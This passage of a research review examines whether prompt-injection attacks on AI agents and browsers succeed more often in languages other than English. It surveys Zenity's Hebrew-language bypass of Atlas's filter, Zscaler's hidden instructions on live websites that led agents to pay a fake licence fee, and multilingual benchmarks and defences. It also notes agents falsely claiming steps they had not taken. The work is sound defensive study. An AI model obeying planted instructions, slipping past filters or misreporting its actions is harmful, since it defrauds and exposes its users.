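In at least one published case, switching languages did help the attacker. According to Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*, published in August 2026, instructions in Hebrew passed a filter in OpenAI's Atlas browser. Zenity describes the filter as tuned for English. The agent then acted on the instructions, so the model evidently understood the Hebrew. People who see language as a weak point worry about this gap between what a model understands and what its filter catches.

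Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in the result, and CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* notes that the company announced a $125 million funding round in the same week. OpenAI acknowledged the report, so the attack is unlikely to have been invented, but a demonstration of this kind shows only that something can happen. Zenity gives no success rates for the two languages. The researchers also changed other things besides the language, so we can't tell how much of the success was due to Hebrew. The choice of Hebrew doesn't mean that filters are especially weak in it, since Zenity is an Israeli company and its researchers may have used Hebrew because they could write it.

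Other safeguards besides the filter also failed, for reasons unrelated to language. *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the findings, quotes Zenity's Michael Bargury as saying that Atlas had more barriers than any other AI browser the company tested. The products from Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity were even more vulnerable. Changing the language may therefore matter mainly when a filter is good enough to stop the English version. If so, better English filters would make other languages more attractive to attackers, and the low numbers in *BrowseSafe++* might not last.

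Zenity agrees with those who put permissions first, and calls for fixed limits in code. Its researchers encountered only one such limit in Atlas. It blocked them, but they achieved the same goal another way.

Before Zenity reported its findings, OpenAI had described a security update to Atlas prompted by a new class of injection attacks. The update included a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's accompanying advice to give the agent specific instructions, because wide latitude makes it easier for hidden content to influence the agent. Neither the update nor the advice dealt specifically with languages.

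Accounts of what OpenAI did afterwards differ. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports that Zenity disclosed its findings to OpenAI in January 2026, and that OpenAI acknowledged them but they were still unpatched in August. It adds that there is no easy patch, because the attack relies on the browser reading web content and acting on it, which is the purpose of an agentic browser. Antipov reports that OpenAI confirmed it had later strengthened Atlas's defences and extended the same measures to the browser features of the ChatGPT app. These accounts could both be right, since a company can make attacks harder without removing their cause. Neither mentions any change to how the filter handles Hebrew or other languages.

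The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reported on 10 July that OpenAI would shut Atlas down on 9 August and move its agentic browsing into a new desktop app, as part of a wider cut in side projects. A support notice from OpenAI gave the same date. There's no reason to think the closure was a response to the Hebrew attack, because it was announced almost a month before Zenity published and The Next Web's explanation is commercial. Outside researchers had only a few days after Zenity published to repeat the test on Atlas. Only a new test could show whether the newer app's filter has the same gap.

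### Other reports of real attacks

Other accounts of attacks are less informative about language. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on live websites. One site posed as the documentation of a Python library and told coding agents they had to buy a three-dollar licence key. The other imitated a cryptocurrency service and asked agents to treat it as the genuine one. Both sites put their instructions in parts of the page that human visitors don't see.

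Zscaler ran its own agent on these sites with 26 different models, and four made the fraudulent payment. Two models accepted the imitation site as legitimate, but only when they did not have the genuine site as a trusted reference. So attacks found on real websites sometimes work, even on fairly recent models, and the other content an agent has read can matter as much as the injection.

Mascellino doesn't mention the language of the hidden instructions. Documentation for Python libraries is usually in English, so the instructions in the first campaign probably were too, but that is a guess. In coverage of Zenity's other research, SecurityWeek describes a malicious email that took over Anthropic's browser extension, and CTech describes a poisoned calendar invitation that worked on Perplexity's browser, but neither article gives the language of the planted text. These cases shouldn't be counted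 as English, because a reporter might not know the language or think to mention it. To be useful for this question, a threat report would have to record the language of the injection, the page and the user's request, and whether a filter had checked the text before the agent acted on it.

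## Whether agents obey injected instructions more often in other languages

Controlled tests can show whether an agent is more likely to obey an instruction in Turkish than the same instruction in English. A researcher plants an instruction, changes the language of one piece of text, and compares how often the agent obeys. Attacks found on live websites can't show this, because nobody ran the same attack in another language. Only a handful of controlled tests exist, and in most of them the researchers changed the language of some text other than the injected instruction.

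### The standard tests are in English

Researchers usually measure agents' vulnerability to injection with benchmarks, which are shared collections of tasks and attacks. AgentDojo, one of the best known, gives an agent simulated tools for email, banking, calendars and shopping, and hides instructions in the data the tools return. InjecAgent tests a single step. It gives the agent a simulated tool's output containing an injection and checks whether the agent's next action follows it. Agent Security Bench covers more kinds of attack, including false entries in an agent's memory, but runs them in scripted scenarios. WASP lets a browser agent work through a whole task on a website, with an injection somewhere on the page.

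Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared these four and one other with *INFUSE*, their new benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line. They used six properties, such as how realistic the environment is and how long the tasks run. Language isn't one of them, and they acknowledge that *INFUSE* is only in English.

Attack success varied widely in their tests even though the language stayed fixed. On average 19.6% of attacks succeeded, but the rate ranged from 3.2% for the most resistant of the 19 models to 41.9% for the least. The average fell to 15.4% when fixed checks judged the runs instead of a language model. That four-point gap is nearly as large as some of the language effects that other researchers report.

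When Hofman and colleagues introduced *MAPS* in 2025, they wrote that existing agent benchmarks were only in English. The collection by Chen and colleagues covers many languages, but they built it mainly to test detectors.

### Translating the user's request

*MAPS* combines tasks from four benchmarks, three on ordinary work and one on security, Agent Security Bench, which supplied 400 tasks. The first version of *MAPS* translated all the tasks into ten languages, including German, Arabic, Korean and Hindi, and the version published in March 2026 has eleven. Google Translate produced a draft of each task and language models corrected it. Bilingual annotators checked a sample of 2,000 translations and judged that 94.4% kept the meaning well enough for them to answer with confidence. The agents' system prompts and tools stayed in English.

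Hofman and colleagues ran the security agent three times in each language, using Qwen2, an older open model from Alibaba. They report that attacks succeeded more often outside English, by 17% in the worst language. That figure combines indirect injections, like the hotel owner's, with attacks typed directly into the prompt, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from indirect injections.

It is less clear whether the attack text was also translated. Hofman and colleagues write that they left the benchmark's adversarial prompts unchanged, along with equations and code, but in their discussion they say that "direct translations of English jailbreak prompts" were enough to make agents break their rules. The dataset description is more specific, so it is more likely that the user's task was in another language and the attack was still in English. If the discussion is right, both were translated,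 and the result doesn't show which change mattered.

Japanese had the lowest attack success rate. Hofman and colleagues attribute this to Qwen2's strength in Japanese, which is plausible, but they tested no other model on these tasks for comparison. They also found a bigger gap from English in the benchmarks where more of the input was in another language, but they used only four benchmarks, each with a different agent. The abstract of the first version called the decline outside English "consistent"; the published abstract does not.

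*NameTrap* (2026) also changed the language of the user's request, but it tested a different attack, which uses the names of variables in a program to steer a coding agent towards writing insecure code. Across ten models and 30 combinations of agent and model, asking for the work in Traditional Chinese raised the average success rate from 22.3% to 27.7%, with increases in 23 combinations. When six coding agents ran on the same model, some became more vulnerable in Chinese and others less. The choice of agent made a much larger difference than the language did. In one comparison, the attack succeeded 56.0% of the time with Aider and between 22.5% and 30.8% with the other five agents.

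*NameTrap* measures how easily an agent picks up a bad suggestion from a variable name, not whether it obeys a stranger's instructions. *NameTrap* still makes the result in *MAPS* more believable, because it used newer models and found the same kind of rise.

It isn't obvious why the language of a trusted request should affect how an agent treats planted text. A model may follow the user's task less reliably in a language it knows less well, which would make a competing instruction more likely to succeed. But a difference in language could also protect the user. If someone writes to an agent in Korean, an English command in a web page sounds less like that person, and Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion suggests that the model would then give it less authority. Neither team tested these explanations.

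A test in Tamil points the other way from *MAPS*, but it is too small to support either side. In *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026), attacks succeeded in 5 of 16 runs with English prompts, 1 of 16 with Tamil prompts, and 5 of 15 with prompts in Tanglish, a mixture of Tamil and English. If language made no difference, a gap at least as wide as the one between English and Tamil would turn up by chance about one time in six.

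### Translating almost everything

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, changed far more text at once. They translated users' tasks, the agents' system prompts and much of the text in the tools into eight languages, including Chinese, Korean, Swahili and Telugu. People who knew each language then graded what the agents did. The exercise brought together AI safety institutes and government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, Kenya and elsewhere. The agents were two unnamed models, a large closed one (Model A) and a smaller open one (Model B).

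In 38 of the roughly 156 tasks in each language, the user made a harmless request and a tool returned text containing an injection. Thirteen of these were fraud tasks from AgentDojo, and 25 were data-leak tasks from InjecAgent. The table shows how many each model handled safely in English and Chinese. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model and type of injection | Safe in English | Safe in Chinese |
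|---|---|---|
| Model A, fraud (13 tasks) | 4 (31%) | 1 (8%) |
| Model A, data leaks (25 tasks) | 21 (84%) | 14 (56%) |
| Model B, fraud (13 tasks) | 3 (23%) | 1 (8%) |
| Model B, data leaks (25 tasks) | 1 (4%) | 5 (20%) |

Model A handled 25 of the 38 tasks safely in English and 15 in Chinese. Model B was slightly safer in Chinese overall, doing worse on fraud by two tasks but better on data leaks by four. It had also resisted so few injections in English that it had little room to get worse. The Australian team, which analysed the Chinese results, concluded that both models were more vulnerable in Chinese, particularly to fraud, but this fits Model A's results better than Model B's.

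An agent could also miss a safe grade without obeying the injection. A run failed if the agent carried out any part of the injected instruction or refused the user's harmless task. Graders marked runs that broke down for technical reasons as impossible to assess, but these runs still counted in the total, which lowered the share graded safe. Breakdowns were common. In Chinese, agents sometimes missed tool calls, claimed to have taken steps they hadn't, or passed English values to tools when the task called for Chinese ones. Some of Model A's ten-task drop may therefore come from failed work rather than obedience to the injection.

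The agents may also have looked safer than they were because some copied the injected text out of a web page or profile as if it were ordinary data, without following the instructions in it. That counts as a pass, but Seah and colleagues think it shows that the injections need to be more realistic.

Telugu is a useful comparison because models have usually seen much less of it than of Chinese. Model A handled 53% of the injected tasks safely in Telugu, compared with 66% in English and 39% in Chinese. If a shortage of training text were the main cause of the lower scores, Telugu should have scored lowest. The comparison is rough, since different teams prepared and graded the Telugu and Chinese tasks. The Canadian team that handled Telugu also left tool names and descriptions in English, because programmers don't usually write them in Telugu, and this may have prevented some errors.

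The Korean results are the strongest sign that agents behave less safely outside English, although they aren't specific to injection. The Korean team compared the grades for 239 runs in Korean with those for the same tasks in English, across all the types of risk in the exercise. The agent passed in English and failed in Korean in 50 cases, and did the reverse in only nine. The team noticed that agents often went straight ahead with a task in Korean, but more often stopped to ask for clarification or confirmation in English. This difference could matter for injections too, because a request for confirmation gives the user a chance to notice that something is wrong.

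The Korean team also reports that neither model successfully refused a task containing an injection. We can't infer from this how many injections succeeded, because an agent can pass such a task without refusing it, by ignoring the planted text and finishing the user's work.

Automated grading would have added another source of error. Seah and colleagues had two language models grade the same runs, and the models' grades differed from the human grades in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili.

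Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages. English was slightly safer overall, but only because of Model A. Each figure in the main exercise comes from a single run. The Chinese result is too uncertain to show that agents in general obey more injections in Chinese, but it is a reason to test further with better-matched tools.

### Agents that work as well in Telugu as in English

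The same difficulty affects any test in which agents fail at ordinary work more often in one language than in another. *Helpful to a Fault* checked for it by giving agents harmless tasks as well as illicit ones, in English and six other languages, and scoring how well they used their tools on the harmless tasks.

Qwen3-Next scored 79.2% in English and between 74.0% and 79.1% in the other languages. Gemini 3 Flash scored 76.0% in English and no lower than 72.9% elsewhere. GPT-5.1 scored 77.8% in English, almost as high in Hindi, Urdu and Telugu, and lowest in French, at 69.6%. This result applies to injection better than the study's other results do. If agents can do ordinary work in Telugu, we shouldn't assume that a planted instruction in Telugu would fail because the agent couldn't carry it out.

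In the illicit tasks, an automated attacker playing the user tried up to ten plans for each of 176 prompts, with up to ten turns of conversation per plan. The researchers estimated how likely the next plan was to succeed if all the earlier ones had failed, and compared each language with English. This method accounts for how quickly an attack works as well as whether it works.

Thirteen of the 18 combinations of model and language showed no clear difference from English. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, and Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu. With 18 comparisons, we would expect about one apparent difference by chance, so some of these five are probably real. But the amount of training data in each language doesn't explain them, since Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in both French and Urdu, and French has far more training data.

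The Telugu result also depends on what counts as success. Telugu was one of the two languages in which Qwen3-Next scored highest on the illicit tasks, but the attacker was less likely to complete a whole plan in Telugu than in English. The researchers read the conversations and found that the agent often called the required tools but got output that didn't help the attacker. Those calls counted toward the score, but completing a plan required a useful result.

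### English instructions in foreign-language documents

Real attackers often put English text on pages in other languages. The closest laboratory equivalent is the multilingual test in *Hidden in Memory*, where a document contains an English instruction for an assistant to save a false memory about its user. The researchers used 200 documents, almost all BBC news articles, with ten in each of 20 languages. They counted an attack as successful if the assistant saved the memory.

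The best baseline is their main set of 500 English examples, in which the false memories are about the user's preferences, beliefs and personal details. The first two columns of figures below show how often the attack succeeded with no defence. The last two show how often a stronger version succeeded when the system prompt included a warning that the researchers had refined by automated search.

| Model | English, no defence | Other languages, no defence | English, with warning | Other languages, with warning |
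|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 99.0% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 15.2% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 87.5% | 64.6% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 95.5% | 25.2% | 17.0% |

Without a defence, the language of the document made almost no difference to five of the six models. The exception was Kimi-K2.6, where the attack's success rate was 7.5 points lower in other languages than in English, a larger drop than sampling error would easily explain. But Kimi wasn't consistently safer with foreign-language documents. When a cruder attack hid the false memory in a fake user review, its success rate against Kimi rose from 62.8% in English to 73.5% in other languages.

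The documents in the two sets differ in more than language. The English ones came from 15 kinds of source, including patents, computer code and legal filings, while the others are mostly news. The content of the false memory also matters, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved it in only 6.5% of English cases when it was meant to make the assistant take actions later. Even so, the results for five models would be unlikely to match this closely if a foreign-language document made much difference.

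The refined warning worked at least as well with foreign-language documents as with English ones, apart from a small rise in successful attacks on GPT-5.4 that could easily be chance. Another defence combined a simpler warning with markers around the untrusted text. On GPT-5.4, the stronger attack got past it in 26.4% of English cases and 49.5% of foreign-language cases. The other five models showed no such jump. A developer who tested that defence only in English would have badly overestimated how well it protected GPT-5.4's users in other languages.

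These rates combine all 20 languages, so they could hide a problem in one of them. The researchers class half the languages as low-resource, but they took the classification from work on summarising news. It counts Korean as low-resource, but not Hausa or Swahili.

For the hotel owner, these results suggest that an English line would work about as well on a Turkish page as on an English one. That may help explain why real attackers so often leave their text in English. The results don't show how a model would treat a Turkish line on a Turkish page, because both the attack and the warning against it were always in English.

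### Translating only the injected instruction

The most direct test is to change only the language of the injected instruction. Google DeepMind did this on a small scale in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). An automated search had produced English instructions designed to make an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 send away a user's passport number. The researchers translated these instructions into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. Translation lowered the success rate for 74% of the instructions, and was especially likely to do so for the most effective ones. Some of the weaker ones worked better after translation, most of all in Chinese.

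The way the team obtained the instructions could explain much of this result, so it may be weaker support than it seems for the view that language adds little. The search revised English text until it worked, so the exact wording of the best instructions was well suited to that model. Translation discards that wording, and an English paraphrase might have weakened the instructions by a similar amount. Chance may also have contributed. Instructions that score highest in one trial tend to do worse in the next, and those that score lowest tend to do better, which is roughly what the team saw.

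A fairer comparison would run the same search in Chinese from the start, with the same number of attempts, and compare the best results in each language. It would also include English paraphrases, to separate the effect of new wording from that of a new language. The DeepMind team doesn't claim to have done this, and describes the experiment as a baseline, not a systematic study.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that successive versions of Gemini became much more capable without becoming similarly more resistant to injection. Models that were better at following instructions were occasionally easier to attack. Gemini 2.5 resisted better after the team trained it on examples of these attacks. So a model that gets better at Turkish may become easier to attack in Turkish unless developers also train it to resist.

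*Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing* used real documents on a larger scale, with about 500 papers accepted by ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers hid instructions with the same meaning in the papers in English, Japanese, Chinese and Arabic. The reviewing model wrote an opinion and used no tools, so the attack is more like the hotel owner's request for a better ranking than the newsletter sign-up.

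The Japanese and Chinese instructions worked, which shows that an injection doesn't need to be in English or in the language of the document around it. This helps balance the Gemini result, because the researchers compared instructions with equivalent meanings rather than translations of the most effective English ones.

The failure of the Arabic instructions is harder to explain. A general shortage of data is probably not the reason, because Joshi and colleagues put Arabic in their highest class along with the other three languages. One possible cause is text extraction. Arabic runs from right to left and its letters change shape according to their neighbours, and software that extracts text from PDF files sometimes reverses or breaks it. If that happened here, the model may never have received a readable instruction. Checking the exact text that reached the model would show whether it did.

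Neither experiment suggests that an attacker would generally do better in another well-resourced language than in English. But neither tested a low-resource language, where people who see language as a weak point expect the largest effect.

### Results by the text that changed language

The results look less contradictory when sorted by which text changed language. The injections' success rate rose most clearly in tests where the user wrote in another language. When only the injection or the document around it changed language, the rate mostly stayed the same or fell. This pattern could still be due to the models each team used, since the rise in *MAPS* comes from a much older model than any in *Hidden in Memory*. Ruling that out would require testing every combination of languages for the request, the page and the injection on the same models, as Zhan and colleagues did for ordinary tasks.

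The table leaves out the Tamil test, which is too small to show a direction.

| Study | Text that changed language | Models | Effect of leaving English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofman and colleagues | User's request, and possibly the attack | Qwen2 | More attacks succeeded, by up to 17% |
| *NameTrap* | User's coding request | Ten models | More attacks succeeded in 23 of 30 combinations |
| Seah and colleagues | Almost everything (Chinese) | Two unnamed models | Model A less safe, Model B slightly safer; failed tool use blurs both |
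| *Helpful to a Fault* | Conversation and tools, with the user as attacker | Qwen3-Next, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash | No consistent direction |
| *Hidden in Memory* | Document around an English injection | Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Almost no change in five models, mixed in Kimi-K2.6 |
| *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* | Injection only | Gemini 2.0 | Lower success for 74% of instructions |
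| *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing* | Injection only | A model acting as reviewer | Still strong in Japanese and Chinese, little or none in Arabic |

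## Telling resistance from failure to understand

Several of the tests so far found that injected instructions worked no better in other languages than in English, and sometimes worse. A low attack success rate can come from the agent resisting the instructions or failing to understand them, and only resistance is likely to last.

A simple formula separates the two explanations:

P(obey) = P(understand) × P(obey given understanding)

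The attack success rate is the share of injected instructions that the agent understands, multiplied by the share of those that it carries out. This formula assumes that an agent never obeys an instruction it hasn't understood.

Suppose an agent understands 90% of injected instructions in English and obeys 10% of the ones it understands. Attacks succeed 0.9 × 0.10 = 9% of the time. In another language, it understands only 40% but obeys 20% of those, so the rate is 0.4 × 0.20 = 8%. A test that reports only the overall rates would make the second language look slightly safer, although the agent is twice as likely to obey an instruction it understands in that language. If a later model understood 90% of instructions in that language and still obeyed 20% of those, the rate would rise to 18%. To keep it at 8%, developers would have to reduce the share of understood instructions that the model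 obeys from 20% to about 9%.

These figures are invented, but earlier research on jailbreaks used a similar idea. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues, who counted separately how often a model gave a relevant response and how many of those responses were harmful.

To use the formula, researchers need to measure understanding as well as obedience. One way is to ask the model for an English summary of the instruction. A stricter way is to have the user make the same request. If the agent signs up for the hotel's newsletter when its user asks in Turkish, it understands the request and can carry it out. If it ignores the same sentence on the web page, that is good evidence of resistance.

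### Understanding and harm in ten models

In the retrieval study mentioned earlier, Nawal and colleagues measured understanding and harm on the same texts. For each of 296 harmful requests, the model decides whether to fetch the page the user names. If it tries to fetch the page, it receives a saved copy and writes an answer, which another model scores for harm.

The requests were in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Four of the ten models were small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), two were open models with about 30 billion parameters, and four were commercial models that newer versions have since replaced.

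As reported earlier, models fetched the page more often when the harmful request wasn't in English. To check whether they just used tools more freely outside English, the researchers gave eight of the models harmless requests to summarise the same pages. The commercial models fetched about 95% of these pages in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, their rate rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, so they were much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo. When a harmful request gave no address, the commercial models also searched the web more often if it wasn't in English.

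To measure understanding, the researchers showed each model the request without any tools and asked it for a one-sentence summary in English. The table compares English with the average for Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, the four languages with the least web text. The last row for each group covers only cases where the model fetched the page.

| Models | Measure | English | Four lower-resource languages |
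|---|---|---|---|
| Small open | Understood the request | 99.0% | 32.0% |
| | Fetched the page | 61.7% | 92.1% |
| | Gave a harmful answer | 64.3% | 52.7% |
| Larger open | Understood the request | 99.7% | 78.7% |
| | Fetched the page | 33.1% | 39.9% |
| | Gave a harmful answer | 56.0% | 62.8% |
| Commercial | Understood the request | 99.8% | 87.6% |
| | Fetched the page | 39.1% | 70.9% |
| | Gave a harmful answer | 46.5% | 60.7% |

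The small models gave fewer harmful answers in the lower-resource languages, but this doesn't show that they were safer, because they understood only a third of the requests. Their refusal rate stayed at about a quarter, while the estimated share of unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. The commercial models understood most of the requests and gave more harmful answers than in English.

The researchers also used an automated audit to classify 200 non-harmful answers from small models required to answer in Chinese or Hindi. It classed 40.0% as genuine refusals, while another 51.5% either blamed the language or failed to give a usable answer. The second figure falls to 34.5% if vague, generic answers are left out, since these could be a way of withholding help on purpose. In Igbo and Swahili, only 17.9% of non-harmful answers were genuine refusals. No human checked the audit's categories,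 so the exact shares are uncertain, but there is a large difference from the commercial models, whose non-harmful answers were mostly refusals in all four languages.

### When an agent acts without understanding

The same data can be used to test the formula's assumption. Nawal and colleagues matched each request's summary to the same model's answer. They also reported results without the copyright requests, for which a harmful answer only means one that reproduces protected text. When the small models understood a request in the four lower-resource languages, they gave harmful answers 71.0% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the same requests in English. When they didn't understand it, the rate was 53.7%, compared with 63.8% in English. The drop in harmful answers therefore came from failures of understanding, as the formula predicts.

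But 53.7% is still far from zero. The page was in English and contained the harmful material, so a model could probably pass it on without knowing what the user had asked. Fetching the page took even less understanding. The small models could summarise only 10.0% of the Igbo requests but fetched the page for 92.2% of them, perhaps because a web address was enough of a hint. Models may also have understood part of a request without their summaries showing it.

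An injection could work in the same way if the page itself suggests the action. An agent that can't read the hotel owner's line might still fill in the newsletter form because the form is there. Suppose this happened with 5% of the instructions that the agent in the invented example didn't understand. In the second language, 3 of the 8 percentage points would come from those instructions, and the agent would have obeyed 12.5% of the instructions it understood, not 20%. Researchers can check for this by running the agent on a page that has the form but no injected line.

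The rise in fetching shows that an agent can act on text it barely understands, and that a low rate of harm in a language the model reads badly is poor evidence of resistance. Both points should also apply to injections, because they depend on what the model can read and not on who wrote the text. But Nawal and colleagues tested harmful requests from users, not injections, so the rise doesn't show that agents obey injected instructions more often in Igbo or Swahili.

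### How far agents lag outside English

Most injections ask for an action, so an agent also has to be able to carry it out. Three benchmarks from 2026 measured how well agents complete ordinary tasks in different languages.

*BABELARENA* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adapted 699 tasks into 23 languages and tested five leading models. Success rates ranged from 45.3% to 51.3% in seven high-resource languages and from 36.4% to 44.8% in eight low-resource ones, including Khmer, Burmese and Telugu. Each model's success rate was between 5.7 and 9.5 points lower in the low-resource group. In a sample of failed runs, a larger share of the agents' errors involved using tools and managing steps in Thai and Tamil than in English and Chinese. The agents also got stuck in loops more often, and in Tamil they sometimes gave tools values in the wrong language. If an agent got stuck like this while trying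 to obey an injected instruction, a simple test would count it as having resisted.

Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026), in *LOWAGENT*, tested a situation closer to the hotel case. They built six working websites, including a shop, a forum and a railway booking service, each in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic. Three inexpensive commercial models completed 83.6% to 86.4% of the tasks in English and scored 1.5 to 16.6 points lower in the other languages. Some open models did much worse, and one fell from 40.9% in English to 6.4% in Amharic.

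The gap also depends on which text is in the other language. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents in Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. Agents completed 62% of tasks when everything was in English, 61% when only the conversation was in another language, and 51% when the conversation, tools, company policies and databases all were. They completed 55% when only the tool descriptions were translated, but that test used two of the three models.

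In *SEATauBench*, breaking the company's guidelines was among the agents' most common mistakes, and they did it more often in the fully translated version. Agents might also be less reliable in that setting at following a guideline to ignore commands on web pages, but this is a guess because the benchmark has no injections.

### What happens to risk as the gap closes

The gap is already small for some models, and training can narrow it. Monjur and colleagues trained two open models on 450 short web tasks across the five languages. Both improved by around 5% overall, and by more in the four other languages than in English. The training rewarded actions that matched a correct solution but didn't teach the models to ignore injected instructions, so it could improve their understanding without making them more resistant.

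An agent can perform well in many languages and still handle distracting text badly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the smallest language gap of the commercial models that Monjur and colleagues tested, but it coped worst with unwanted text on the page. When they added a cookie notice and an app advertisement to every site, its success rate fell from about 80% to below 20% across the languages. An agent could fail by accepting the offer or by never closing the notice, so the success rate doesn't measure how often agents obeyed the added text.

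Among the six open models in the retrieval study, harmful answers were more common in the languages that a model understood better. Among the four commercial models, they were less common in those languages, although that result could be chance. One possible explanation is that better understanding first makes a model more useful to an attacker, and that safety training catches up later. The results of *Helpful to a Fault* would fit the later stage, since its agents worked about equally well in every language and were mostly no easier to misuse outside English.

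Correlations across ten models are limited evidence for this. But if it's right, the risk would be greatest in languages that models have only recently learned to read well, and a low attack success rate from a year earlier would be a poor guide to the current risk.

### Translation that changes the instruction

Most multilingual tests start from English text and machine-translate it. A bad translation can make an instruction vaguer, so the attack fails for reasons unrelated to the agent. It can also soften a harmful request, so a model is more likely to accept it.

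Benchmarks of ordinary tasks show how large these errors can be. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) attributes 55% of the performance gap between English and ten other languages to real failures by the agents, 35% to translation defects and 10% to automatic grading. For *GAIA-v2-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026) repaired tasks that an earlier project had translated with little editing, and agents' success rates rose by up to 32.7%. All three work for LILT, a translation company with an interest in showing that careful translation matters, but both results suggest that translation defects lower agents' scores.

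Attacks are sensitive to translation too. When native speakers replaced machine translation in Marx and Dunaiski's jailbreaking tests, the success rate rose most in Afrikaans. It rose by 12 to 13 points in isiXhosa and isiZulu, and by only one in Swahili. Better translation may not explain all of the increase, because the native speakers also carried on the conversations.

Nawal and colleagues helped separate the effects of wording and language by translating the non-English requests back into English before showing them to the commercial models. The models fetched the page for 39.1% of the original English requests.

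| Language | Fetched, request in that language | Fetched, request translated back into English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 44.0% | 45.6% |
| Hindi | 43.4% | 42.1% |
| Igbo | 73.3% | 50.0% |
| Swahili | 55.0% | 42.7% |

After the second translation, the models were reading English again, so any rate above 39.1% must come from changes in wording or from chance. These could explain all or most of the rise for Chinese and Hindi, about a third of it for Igbo, and about a quarter for Swahili. These shares may be too high, because the second translation also changes the wording. They suggest that language itself had an effect in Igbo and Swahili, and perhaps very little in Chinese and Hindi.

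A second check is to drop the doubtful translations. Only 74.0% of the Igbo requests passed a strict automated audit. When the researchers kept only those that all three automated judges had accepted, the average rise in fetching across the ten models was 23.3 points, down from 27.5. A review by native speakers would have been a better test, but the researchers couldn't find suitable ones. Native speakers reviewed 1,004 pieces of text for *SEATauBench* and found only four errors serious enough to change the correct action or result.

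A test of injections needs the English paraphrases suggested earlier and a native speaker to confirm that each translated instruction means the same as the original.

### Judges that read some languages badly

Researchers often use a language model to decide whether an attack succeeded. If that model is poor at Igbo, it can label nonsense as a refusal or miss a harmful answer.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual work. Eight of them didn't compare the judge with any reference, and 15 relied on a single family of models. The review cites a test of how consistently judges rate equivalent texts in 25 languages. Agreement averaged about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was worst in low-resource languages. Most of the 33 papers are about tasks such as translation and summarising, where quality is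 a matter of degree.

Judges can do better when they only have to decide whether a response is safe or unsafe. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), agreement between native speakers and the judge, on the same kind of scale, was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. Agreement also depended on the type of verdict when Zhou and colleagues had humans label 185 responses. Their two automatic judges agreed with the humans more often about refusals than about harmful compliance.

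Good agreement in Hindi doesn't mean the judge is reliable in Igbo. When Nawal and colleagues translated a sample of Igbo answers into English and had the same judge score them again, the share rated harmful rose from 46.6% to 57.1%. Either the judge had missed some harm in Igbo or the translation made the answers look worse. In all four lower-resource languages, a second judge from another company rated fewer answers harmful than the first.

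For many injections, researchers can avoid the problem by checking what the agent did. Ordinary software can record whether the agent submitted the newsletter form, whatever language it was working in. This is why Nawal and colleagues' figures for fetching pages are more reliable than their figures for harmful answers. Detecting a biased hotel ranking still requires reading it, and comparing the automatic judge's verdicts with a sample from native speakers of each language would show how far to trust the judge.

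### Too few attacks in each language

A test can include many attacks and still have very few in any one language. *Hidden in Memory*, for example, had ten documents per language. If all ten attacks in a language failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate all ten would fail about one time in twenty.

Single runs add more noise. The most successful model in Kuang and colleagues' tests completed 51.3% of tasks in an average run in the high-resource languages, but it completed the same tasks in all three runs only 34.3% of the time. Repeating each attack reduces this noise, and using the same instructions in every language prevents a few unusually easy ones from distorting the comparison.

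Testing many languages also makes it more likely that one will look different by chance. Zhou and colleagues compared refusals on 190 harmful requests and found three differences of about five points, none of which remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In the retrieval study, the rise in fetching remained significant after a similar correction in all six languages. That analysis also accounted for the fact that ten models' responses to the same request aren't independent.

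Separating resistance from poor understanding takes even larger samples. In the invented example, the agent obeys 10% of the instructions it understands in one language and 20% in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 200 understood instructions in each language. Because the agent understands only 40% of instructions in the second language, they would have to plant about 500 there and about 220 in English. A budget of 1,000 attacks would cover that comparison, but not a third language that the agent understands equally badly.

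## Whether filters and training hold up outside English

An injected instruction can also fail because a detector flags the page before the agent reads it. If that detector was trained mainly on English, it may miss the Turkish line on the hotel page and may also block harmless Turkish pages. How often it makes each mistake depends partly on the threshold its developer set for flagging a page.

### From a score to a decision

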